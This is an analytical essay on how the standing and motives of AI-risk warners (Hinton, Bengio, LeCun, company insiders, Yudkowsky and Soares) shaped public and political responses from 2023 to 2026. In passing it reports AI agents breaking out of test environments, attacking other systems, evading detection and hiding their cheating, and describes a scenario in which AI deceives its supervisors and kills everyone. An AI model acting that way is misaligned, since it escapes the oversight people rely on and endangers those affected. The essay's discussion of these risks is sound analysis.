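Hinton left Google at the end of April 2023, aged 75, after working there part-time for a decade. He had thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but had changed his mind. He had not signed that March's open letter calling for a pause in AI training because he did not want to criticise Google or its competitors in public while he worked there. When the *New York Times* implied that he had resigned to criticise Google, he corrected it the same day in a tweet, reproduced in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023). He wrote that he had left "so that I could talk about the dangers of AI" without considering the effect on Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly.

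Resigning over safety is good evidence of sincerity when the person gives up a lot. Hinton gave up less than most employees would have, since he was past the usual retirement age and left Google on good terms. He did make a different sacrifice by saying publicly that the work he was famous for might turn out to be a disaster.

Bengio summarises Hinton's argument for why machines would overtake people, from a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge that May. A digital model can run as many identical copies, which can pool what each has learned. People have to share their knowledge in words, and speech carries only about 39 bits of information a second. An ordinary gigabit network cable carries about 25 million times as much. So if a machine learned by the same principles as a human brain, its hardware should take it well beyond human ability. Readers can follow this argument without deferring to a Turing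 Award winner, but someone who builds neural networks is better placed to judge how easily copies can share what they learn.

Bengio changed his position over several months. GPT-4 reasoned visibly better than ChatGPT, although its designers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. Bengio had argued in his papers that such reasoning needed ingredients the models lacked. He also began to worry about misuse, because anyone could retrain a harmless model for malicious purposes at almost no cost. AutoGPT had already turned chat models into agents that acted on the internet. After reading more safety research, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

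The press often focused more on the men's feelings than on these arguments. On 31 May the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio denies saying so. He had told the BBC that it was emotionally challenging to build a career around doing something good for humanity and then doubt it.

LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta. According to Digital Trends, he expected AI to surpass human intelligence eventually, though only after years if not decades. He called the idea that such a system would escape human control "preposterously ridiculous" and "not the way anything works in the world". He therefore disagreed with Hinton mainly about what would happen once machines became smarter than people. He still dismissed the danger in 2024, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked him whether a smart enough AI could threaten humanity and he called the idea "complete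 B.S.", as TechSpot reported.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Campaigners published two short texts that spring, about two months apart.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 22 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 |
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety |
| Demand | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority |
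| 2018 laureates who signed | Bengio | Hinton and Bengio |
| Other signatories | Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Stuart Russell | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the US congressman Ted Lieu, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid |

The pause letter had more signatures, eventually over 30,000, but many were unverified. Early lists included a false entry for Xi Jinping, and LeCun had to deny that he had signed. Many people also misunderstood the demand. Bengio told WNYC Studios that the signatories had asked to stop work only on the most powerful systems, not all AI research.

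The organisers of the May statement kept it to 22 words and did not ask anyone to stop doing anything, which probably explains the better list of signatories. A chief executive could sign it and continue training new models, and Hinton, who had left Google, could sign without embarrassing an employer. In *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, Heaven called the number of high-profile people who had spoken up by that June striking.

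Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) observed that Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the former statesman Henry Kissinger had all warned about AI, but that warnings from insiders in AI research were "attracting particular attention". This is a reporter's impression rather than a count, but it suggests that editors looked for relevant expertise, since Musk and Kissinger were far more famous than Hinton.

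Critics of the pause letter pointed to its sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, which counted Musk's foundation as a major donor. Musk had also set up a new AI company that same month, so he stood to gain if his competitors paused. Bengio had no such interest, but he signed the same letter. A famous co-signatory can bring a warning both attention and suspicion.

The May statement met the opposite suspicion, that the companies whose executives had signed it were using fear to entrench themselves. Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and the Chinese company Baidu, wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. VentureBeat reported that by that autumn he and LeCun considered such fears overblown, or even a story that large technology companies were using to consolidate power. Hinton replied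 that his departure from Google did not fit this theory. That is a fair defense of his own motives, but it isn't evidence about the motives of Sam Altman or the other executives who signed.

Other critics did not accept the statement as analysis. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group concerned with the power of technology companies, said that much of the talk was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis", according to the institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). The statement was open to this complaint because it contained only a one-sentence conclusion and a list of names. Readers who did not look elsewhere for the reasons could judge it only by who had signed.

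### What officials did in 2023

Officials responded to both texts. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act wrote that they shared some of the pause letter's concerns but did not agree with its more alarmist statements, and they called for a global summit on AI. No government ordered a pause, and no leading company announced one.

The day after the May statement, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully. A week later he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the one-sentence statement aloud in her annual speech to the European Parliament, then suggested that the world needed a scientific panel on AI like the one on climate change.

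The summit is weaker evidence of the laureates' influence than the von der Leyen speech. Six days before the statement came out, Sunak had already discussed "existential threats" with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and governments were also watching ChatGPT spread faster than almost any earlier product. The speech shows that the statement's words reached von der Leyen, although she attributed them to hundreds of AI developers, academics and experts rather than to two prize-winners.

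A little over six weeks after Bengio testified to a Senate subcommittee in July, the two senators who had led the hearing proposed a licensing system for advanced AI, but Congress never passed it. The proposal partly matched what Bengio wanted, since he had called for governments to register AI developers and regulate them much as they regulate drug companies. However, Altman had recommended licensing to the same subcommittee in May, so the senators may have had the idea before Bengio spoke.

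Counts of political attention do not separate these influences either. Stanford University's AI Index found that mentions of AI in legislative proceedings worldwide rose from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023. The total includes speeches about jobs, schools and deepfakes, and ChatGPT alone could account for the increase. A useful count would track legislators' statements about loss of control or extinction weekly and record whom they cited.

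Surveys from that summer have the same limitation. Taylor (2023) reported in mid-June on a survey in which almost half of chief executives thought AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. Nobody had asked the same executives in April, before Hinton's warning, so the result cannot show whether he had frightened them.

### Bengio's official report

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, participating governments agreed to support an international scientific report on advanced AI, and Bengio became its chair. The newsletter Obsolete described the report as the first significant attempt to create something like the UN's climate panel, but for AI. His team published an interim version in May 2024 and the full report in January 2025.

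Ninety-six experts produced the first full edition of Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated an advisory panel. The British government supplied the secretariat but gave the writers full control over the content. Hinton was a senior adviser, as was Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to take the AI Impacts survey because of its "AI-doomer" questions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, prominent critics of exaggerated claims about AI, also took part. LeCun is not listed as a contributor, though Meta reviewed the text.

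This breadth left less room for Bengio's own views. The experts recommended no policies, acknowledged that they still disagreed on many questions, and included a disclaimer that the report did not represent the chair's views. Loss of control got about ten pages, roughly as many as the labour market and slightly fewer than the environment. A reader who knew Bengio only from this document might not guess how worried he was. But officials could cite the report without endorsing his opinions, which would have been harder with an open letter.

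In a joint foreword to the first edition, the British and French technology ministers welcomed it as a "landmark report", but also described AI as "the defining opportunity of our generation". They published it for a summit in Paris that February, where attention had shifted towards investment. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

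The second edition, which Bengio also chaired, came out in February 2026 with more than 100 contributors. The US Department of Commerce had supplied a member of the first edition's advisory panel, but the United States declined to back the second. Bengio's standing was the same as a year earlier, and the evidence of risk had, if anything, grown. The change in the US response had far more to do with a new administration that regarded AI safety as an obstacle to competing with China than with anything about the author.

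### The Nobel Prize and the superintelligence statement

In October 2024 Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, for decades-old discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible. On the day of the announcement, he told the Nobel organisation's interviewer that he hoped the prize would make him more credible when he said that language models really understood what they were saying. In his speech at the Nobel banquet, he warned again about creating digital beings more intelligent than people.

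It is hard to tell whether the Nobel Prize made Geoffrey Hinton's warnings more credible. The prize added nothing to his knowledge of AI, and computer scientists already knew his record. It probably mattered most to people who had never heard of the Turing Award. In late 2026, newspapers and broadcasters still introduced him as a "Nobel laureate" or the "godfather of AI", and seldom as a Turing Award winner. The experiment with Vernon Smith's finance paper suggests that a Nobel Prize can greatly improve how a piece of work is received, but those reviewers were judging a paper in Smith's own subject.

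Hinton and Bengio both signed a third text, the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, in October 2025. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. They were a much more mixed group than the signatories of 2023. Besides scientists, they included Prince Harry and Meghan, the entrepreneur Richard Branson, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

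The three texts suggest a trade-off between what a statement demands and who will sign it. The company chiefs signed only the one that committed them to nothing, not the two that would have restricted their business. In 2025, political breadth made up for their absence, since few people could dismiss a list that included both Bannon and Rice as the work of one party. Most of the new signatories had no special knowledge of AI, so their names showed how widely the worry had spread but added little to what Hinton and Bengio could say about whether it was justified. No government has adopted the proposed ban.

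### Attention and policy by late 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the laureates had more access to political leaders than ever before. On 23 September Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. On 13 November Hinton briefed the leaders of the 27 EU countries in Dublin, at their first summit devoted to AI. Burne (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*, reported Hinton's warning to them of what would happen if people could not control the technology. A week later Hinton told Channel 4 News to expect an AI "Chernobyl".

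Inviting Hinton to Dublin did not mean that the leaders had adopted his priorities. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, described the agenda as "competitiveness first", with funding and red tape ahead of guardrails, and the purpose of the debate as catching up with the United States and China. The other outside guest was Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, which needed European governments to spend more on AI.

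Hinton and Bengio have had little success with binding law. They supported California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models, but the governor vetoed it. Public money has been easier to obtain. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build trustworthy AI, received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). This is the clearest case in which the identity of a warning's author must have influenced action, because governments seldom give that much money to a new organisation led by someone unknown. But the governments were also paying for a laboratory, and Bengio would have been a strong candidate to run one whatever he thought about the risk of extinction.

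AI incidents may also have won warnings attention that reputation had not. Bengio began his Security Council speech with the AI agents that had recently broken out of their test environments and attacked other systems, and Stanciuc writes that safety was "suddenly everyone's agenda item" after a year of such incidents. Warnings from people without a Turing Award could also spread widely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported over 110 million views for the resignation post of Jacob Coxon, a little-known Anthropic researcher.

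### What a laureate knows

The most common objection to Hinton and Bengio is that skill in building neural networks does not make anyone an expert on the future of humanity. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, made this point about Coxon in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Marcus argued that Coxon was in a position to know about some of the things he discussed but lacked expertise in others, and complained that the media too rarely tell the two apart.

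Bengio largely concedes this. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he breaks the danger into four probabilities and multiplies them together in a formula:

risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, so a catastrophe requires A, then B or C, and then the failure of D. Bengio suggests polling experts for the four values, and writes that they would need a background in several fields, "not just in AI". He adds that cutting the number of people with access to a dangerous system by a factor of a thousand would cut the risk by almost the same factor. Criminologists and security services are at least as qualified as computer scientists to estimate how many people would misuse such a system.

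People outside the field sometimes consult AI researchers on subjects beyond their expertise. Hinton has said that Downing Street officials consulted him and that he advised them to introduce a universal basic income. He may be right about that policy, but his Nobel Prize in Physics is weak evidence for it.

The laureates' track records are a better guide to their judgment than their prizes, and those records are mixed. All three backed neural networks for decades while most of their colleagues considered the approach a dead end, and progress since 2022 has vindicated Hinton and LeCun against critics who expected deep learning to stall. Hinton was less accurate on a question that involved institutions as well as technology. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ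 many radiologists, and he has since said that he spoke too broadly. LeCun, by contrast, has underestimated AI. In early 2022 he doubted that a model trained only on text, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots could explain this.

The laureates deserve some extra trust about what neural networks will be able to do, but less about how quickly society will change as a result, and their warnings depend on both.

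### When the laureates disagree

LeCun's dissent matters more than one vote among thousands of researchers. He, Hinton and Bengio won their prize for work on neural networks, about four years before Hinton and Bengio began to warn about extinction, so their views on AI risk played no part in their selection. An open letter, by contrast, is signed only by people who agree with it.

One dissenter can offset most of the effect of two warnings. Under the invented figures for the careful scientist, who warns 90% of the time if a danger is real and 30% of the time if it is not, two warnings multiply the odds of danger by nine and a failure to warn divides them by seven. A reader who starts at 10% and hears all three men would therefore end at only 12.5%, even if the three had formed their views independently. If LeCun would instead dismiss a real danger half of the time and an unreal one 95% of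 the time, the reader would end at about 34%. Most of the difference depends on how ready LeCun would be to admit a danger if he saw one.

LeCun's interests give some reason to doubt his view of AI risk. In 2023 he worked for Meta, and he now runs AMI Labs, a company founded on the idea that today's language models are the wrong route to intelligence. Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported him saying in Seoul in October 2026 that robots need an entirely new kind of AI system that predicts what to do next, much as people do. Bengio has interests too, since LawZero's funding depends on governments taking the danger seriously, while Hinton probably has the least to gain of the three.

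Readers can also judge LeCun's reasons directly. He argued in Seoul that AI is not clever enough to control humanity, that outside mathematics and software it mostly replays existing human knowledge, and that it improves too gradually for a superhuman system to appear overnight. The exception for software is large, because it includes breaking into other people's computers, which AI agents had done in July.

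The laureates have described those break-ins in opposite ways. In Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun says the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blames leaky, badly designed test environments. Bengio, in his speech at the UN Security Council, said that agents had acted against instructions, tried to evade detection and altered their answers to hide their cheating. Both can be partly right, since an agent may pursue the task it was given and ignore the limits that came with it. If LeCun is right about the cause, better engineering should stop the incidents. If they continue in well-built environments, Bengio's explanation becomes more plausible. People can check this within a few years, unlike a forecast of extinction.

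Part of the disagreement is about what caution requires. Bengio recalls a 1939 dispute between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, when Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10%. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. LeCun's position resembles Fermi's, and two people can disagree in this way even if they estimate the risk equally. But LeCun's "zero concerns" goes further than Fermi did, and Bengio's standard counts against it. In 2023 Bengio wrote that expressing certainty of doom and ridiculing other people's views as science fiction were equally incompatible with an open mind.

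### Old arguments in famous mouths

Little of what Hinton and Bengio say about losing control was new in 2023. Alan Turing, after whom the award is named, said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell had since worked out the argument in detail. *Neuron Makers*, an online history of the field, argues that the laureates still made a difference. It describes the pause letter as a complete failure on its own terms, but says it "changed who was allowed to ask the question", because until then people had found it easy to dismiss readers of Bostrom and members of online rationalist groups.

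This is Merton's argument about visibility, and it fits the sequence of events. But it is hard to test, because ChatGPT came out four months before the letter and would have made the question more respectable anyway.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work, Bengio writes that AI researchers predicted most of today's harms years or decades ago. He admits that he minimised the arguments of colleagues who thought the field was building something unsafe, and that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" to continue work he loved. If so, his earlier indifference was weak evidence against the danger, although many people would have treated it as an expert's judgement.

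His agreement with Russell adds some evidence, as does his agreement with Hinton, even though he and Russell did not discover the danger independently. He knew Russell's argument for several years and had strong reasons to find fault with it, but he never found a flaw that let him carry on as before.

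## Warnings from company insiders and from outsiders

Hinton was famous before he left Google, so his job there added little to his standing. Most people who leave an AI company to warn about it are unknown outside the field. Their main credential is that they have seen things the public has not, and readers can seldom check what they saw.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They listed dangers ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction, but most of the letter was about who gets to know. AI companies, they wrote, hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. The companies have only weak obligations to share it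 with governments, and none to share it with the public. That leaves employees among the few people who can hold them to account, and confidentiality agreements keep employees quiet. The signatories asked companies to commit to four things:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish critics by withholding pay they have already earned;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body;
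- to let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

According to TIME, eleven of the thirteen people who signed the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" worked or had worked at OpenAI. The four who still worked there all signed anonymously. The only current employee of any company to give a name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, while six of the eight former employees gave theirs. Current OpenAI employees evidently thought that signing was risky. Their anonymity also made their signatures harder to weigh, since readers could not tell how senior they were or what they worked on. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, which gave it some of the credibility that its six anonymous signatories could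 not.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, had the best-documented stake. Quartz reported that OpenAI employees who refused to sign its confidentiality agreements lost their equity, and that Kokotajlo left because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. His refusal to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI could have cost him $2 million, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). OpenAI dropped the threat to cancel equity in May 2024, after the news site Vox had reported on it. Kokotajlo therefore no longer risked that money when he signed the letter in June, but he couldn't have known that OpenAI would drop the threat when he refused to sign the promise.

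The signatories' complaint also affects how much the public should infer from insiders' silence. The silence of the invented employee who would face severe consequences for speaking lowered a reader's estimate from 10% to 5.5%. If a confidentiality agreement makes that employee one-fifth as likely to warn, whether the danger is real or not, a warning is as persuasive as before, but silence lowers the estimate only to 9.2%. Under strict agreements, staff silence is almost no evidence of whether a company's systems are safe.

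One signatory, William Saunders, testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. A year later California passed SB 53, which protects some employees of AI companies who report catastrophic risks. The law is closer to what the signatories asked for than any law is to what Hinton and Bengio have asked for. But OpenAI's agreements had been in the news for weeks before the letter, and legislators could have acted on those reports alone.

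Speaking up has become easier since 2024. Johnston (2026) notes in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies endorsed developing ways to pace the most advanced AI. About a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous, compared with nearly half in 2024. Dario Amodei also signed, so Anthropic researchers who did the same were agreeing with their chief executive. Signing was therefore weaker evidence of courage than it had been in 2024, but the larger number of signatures is much better evidence of how common the worry is.

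### *Situational Awareness*

Also in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, online. Then in his early twenties, he had spent about a year on OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. He argued that AI would keep improving as companies used more data and computing power, that it would soon match and then exceed human intelligence, and that the United States had to get there before China. He made insider status part of his argument, writing that only a few hundred people could see what was coming and that most of them worked in San Francisco and the AI laboratories.

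Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for leaking internal information. He says the "leak" was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, and that the company was punishing him for a memo that called its security "egregiously insufficient". An OpenAI spokesperson denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Readers who cannot see the memo or the document have no good way to choose between these accounts.

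Unlike Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner stood to gain from being believed. When he published the essay, he launched a hedge fund of the same name to invest in companies that would benefit from the AI boom. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, and it had returned 47% after fees in the first half of that year. The journalist Sharon Goldman (2026) described its strategy as a bet that electricity and computing capacity would be the real bottlenecks. The fund does well if companies build as fast as they can, which many people worried about extinction want to prevent.

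A spokesperson for Aschenbrenner's fund told Fortune that he had put almost all his net worth into it. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, presented this as a reason to take him seriously. The investment is good evidence that Aschenbrenner expects very capable AI soon, but little if any evidence that he thinks such AI is dangerous, because someone who expected it to be perfectly safe could invest the same way. One former OpenAI researcher said that Aschenbrenner either no longer considered the existential risk a big deal or was being disingenuous.

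Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" impressed people who had read many like it. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, began it expecting another long essay on AI and finished it thinking that a general or national security official would read it and decide to act. An AI governance expert told Fortune that the ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories and that Aschenbrenner had packaged them very well. Aschenbrenner hired Carl Shulman, a co-author of the Singularity Institute's 2010 paper, as director of research at his investment fund. Shulman had helped make the case for a small nonprofit and was now making a related case to investors, who paid far more attention.

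Fortune reported that policymakers and national security officials passed Aschenbrenner's essay around, but it named none of them. The best-known reader it named is Ivanka Trump, who praised the essay on social media and held no public office at the time. It is plausible that senior officials read the essay, and Aschenbrenner has since held private discussions with policymakers. But no official has been publicly identified as a reader, whereas one has been for Kokotajlo's later work.

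Investors found Aschenbrenner persuasive as an insider, but he lost some credibility over the essay with his old allies, from whom he had learned the argument. Many safety researchers felt that he had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch, and one told Fortune that people worried about extinction "basically think he sold out". Aaronson feared that officials who wanted to speed up AI to beat China would use the essay, regardless of what Aschenbrenner believed.

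### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, and in April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario. In it, a fictional American company uses AI to automate its programming and then its research, so that each generation of AI builds the next one faster. The company's systems learn to deceive the people supervising them, and a Chinese competitor is close behind. In one ending, the company keeps racing and its AI eventually kills everyone, and in the other, it slows down and regains control.

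Kokotajlo had another credential besides his time at OpenAI. In 2021, before he worked there, he published a forecast of AI's progress up to 2026 that readers later judged unusually accurate. The philosopher Goldman thinks novices can use this kind of track record to judge experts, and it doesn't depend on inside information. Alexander, who writes a widely read blog, helped write the scenario, so part of its success must be due to prose that few forecasters could produce.

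The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast in May 2025. The newspaper gave the transcript a title about the guest, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Later that month Douthat interviewed JD Vance, the American vice president, who said he had not listened to the Kokotajlo episode but had read Kokotajlo's paper. Vance did not name the paper, but the episode had been about *AI 2027*. His statement is a first-hand account by a named official, which is much better evidence than a report that unnamed officials circulated an essay. In *AI #117*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the statement as encouragement for writers, since it showed that even the vice president might read their essays.

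Reading *AI 2027* did not commit Vance to much. When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, and worried that China would carry on. He was at least considering a pause, three months after he had dismissed AI safety at the Paris summit. But a race with China is also the main reason the characters in *AI 2027* fail to slow down, so the scenario could leave a reader more afraid of AI or of losing the race. No American policy can be traced to the scenario. Kokotajlo has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which he discussed on a podcast from Lawfare, a website about law and national security.

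### A book from outside the industry

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025 as outsiders, with no confidential information from an AI company to reveal. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and had studied AI risk for far longer than Kokotajlo or Aschenbrenner. They argued that companies grow modern AI through training instead of designing it piece by piece, that nobody can reliably choose the goals that result, and that a system much smarter than people would pursue its goals at the cost of human lives. They called for an international agreement to stop anyone from building such a system.

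The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list in its first week. The ranking doesn't show how many people bought or finished it, but the institute's papers had never had that much success with the general public. The publisher also gathered the kind of endorsements that GiveWell had looked for and not found in 2012. They came from Ben Bernanke, a Nobel laureate in economics and former chairman of the Federal Reserve; the actor Stephen Fry; and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Shanahan wrote that he doubted AI would lead to extinction but that this might be a failure of his own imagination. Such an endorsement vouches for the authors as worth hearing but leaves open whether they are right.

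Reviewers disagreed about the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and some also judged the authors themselves. In *New Scientist*, Jacob Aron assessed the content, finding the book very readable but its argument fatally flawed. In the *New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual, and reading it to being stuck in a room with irritating students on drugs. In the *Atlantic*, Adam Becker objected that Yudkowsky and Soares had failed to make a scientific case, but the headline, "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", was about whom their warning served. The *Guardian*'s review was favourable and mostly explained the book's reasoning. A *New York Times* profile introduced Yudkowsky as a "prophet of doom".

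These are a handful of prominent pieces, and nobody appears to have counted how much space reviewers gave to the authors across all the coverage. Comparisons to a sect may also be a response to the writing, because Yudkowsky and Soares express great certainty and use parables. Having nothing to sell did not protect them from remarks about their motives, since Becker treated them as useful to the industry even though they want to shut it down.

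The officials who endorsed the book had left office, whereas Vance was serving when he read *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI is only one possible explanation for the difference. *AI 2027* is also free, puts dates on its predictions and describes a contest with China in detail, while the book asks governments for something that very few politicians were prepared to consider in 2025.

### Chief executives and the marketing objection

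When executives warn that their products could end humanity, many people take the warning as advertising. IT Brew (2023) said the signatories of that year's extinction statement read like "a who's who of corporate leaders developing the very technology they're cautioning against". Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun raised a similar suspicion that autumn.

Alexander separates three versions of the complaint. The first is that a company calling its AI dangerous is really boasting that it is powerful, since software able to kill everyone should also be able to do routine office work. The second is that talk of extinction distracts newspapers from plagiarism and water use. The third and most popular is regulatory capture, in which companies frighten governments into rules that only a few large firms can meet.

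Alexander's first reply is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. The 10% figure is double the median in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and most of those who answered were academics. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the companies invented the danger, but it doesn't show that the executives are sincere, because they can repeat a widespread belief for selfish reasons. Alexander also counts Hinton among the experts with no link to a major AI company, although Hinton worked at Google for a decade.

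The second reply does bear on sincerity. Alexander points to a 62-page record of an October 2013 conversation in which Amodei discussed with Yudkowsky and others how to deal with the risk of superintelligence. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped to get companies to cooperate on safety. So readers can treat what Amodei said in 2013 as the view of someone with no commercial interest in AI, and what he says now largely as a repetition of it.

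Still, a sincere warning can also be good marketing. Amodei may believe everything he says and still choose when to say it, how forcefully, and which remedies to recommend. Alexander's last reply, that all these plots would be very stupid, only partly addresses this possibility. Warnings do invite regulation, but a firm can resist rules that would cost it money while welcoming ones that would hurt its competitors more.

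Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 was an unusual test of the objection. In its prospectus, the company warned that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if developers were careless, as quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). It also admitted that its safeguards might fail. Investors still bought a record $81.3 billion of shares. The warning clearly did not deter them, so making it was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds. There is also no sign that it attracted them, and companies list many risks in prospectuses because investors can sue over omissions.

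### Departing staff as malcontents or believers

People who give up a job to warn the public avoid the objection that their warnings are marketing, but they face two others. The first is that they resent their former employer. OpenAI's account of Aschenbrenner's dismissal invites this reading, as do colleagues' comments to Fortune that he was abrasive. The second is that they belong to a movement that would have warned of danger whatever they saw.

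Johnston documented the second charge after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He collected more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that AI safety is a project of the "woke left". Each line of attack became much more common right after the resignation. Many of the accounts had ties to the AI industry, its lobbying groups or the White House. However, Johnston searched for keywords that expressed hostility, so the posts are weak evidence of how most people reacted to Coxon. He also runs a group that campaigns for regulation of AI companies, and he admits that the well-funded groups that warn about AI deserve scepticism too.

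The usual answer to both charges is that the insiders stood to lose money. Alexander cites Kokotajlo's equity and the millions of dollars that Coxon probably gave up, and people rarely give up that much to settle a grudge. The "Right to Warn" signatories also asked for protections for employees of all AI companies, including firms they had never worked for, which makes revenge a less likely motive.

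Sacrifice is a weaker answer to the charge that an insider belongs to a movement, because believers make sacrifices too. Aschenbrenner co-founded the effective altruism group at Columbia University and worked for Bankman-Fried's charitable fund before he joined OpenAI. Kokotajlo was writing about the dangers of AI before he joined. A person who joins a company convinced that AI could kill everyone and leaves with the same conviction may have learned nothing there that bears on it.

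Executives look sincere if they worried about AI before they had a company, but that early worry also suggests that their view doesn't come from anything they saw there. To avoid doubts about both sincerity and inside knowledge, a person would have to join a company without the belief and acquire it on the job. Hinton comes closest, since he changed his mind while he worked at Google, but he did so by thinking about how machines learn, not because of any company secret.

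How much weight an insider's warning deserves depends on its subject. Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence in OpenAI's conduct, and someone who attended the company's meetings knows more about that than an outside academic. Former employees have only a slight advantage in judging whether a superhuman AI would kill people. They have seen newer models than the public has, but nobody has seen a superhuman one.

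### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they did not trust OpenAI with safety, and it drew many of its first staff from the AI safety community. It had that community's goodwill for most of its history. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement that Amodei signed in 2023, tried to undermine that goodwill.

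On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the centre published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). The signatories said that Anthropic warned of self-improving AI yet raced to build it first. They accused the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while it weakened its own pledges, and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) gives the centre's more detailed charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, in February 2026 dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

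The Center for AI Safety gave itself little prominence in the statement. The list of signatories on the website begins with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and ends with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the centre. Between them are the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Lee Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and three Fields medallists in mathematics. The centre's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says that the centre "joined a rare coalition", while its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), says that the centre led the effort. An attack on a safety company could look like a quarrel between factions if it came from a safety nonprofit, but not when it comes from Harvard professors and Fields medallists.

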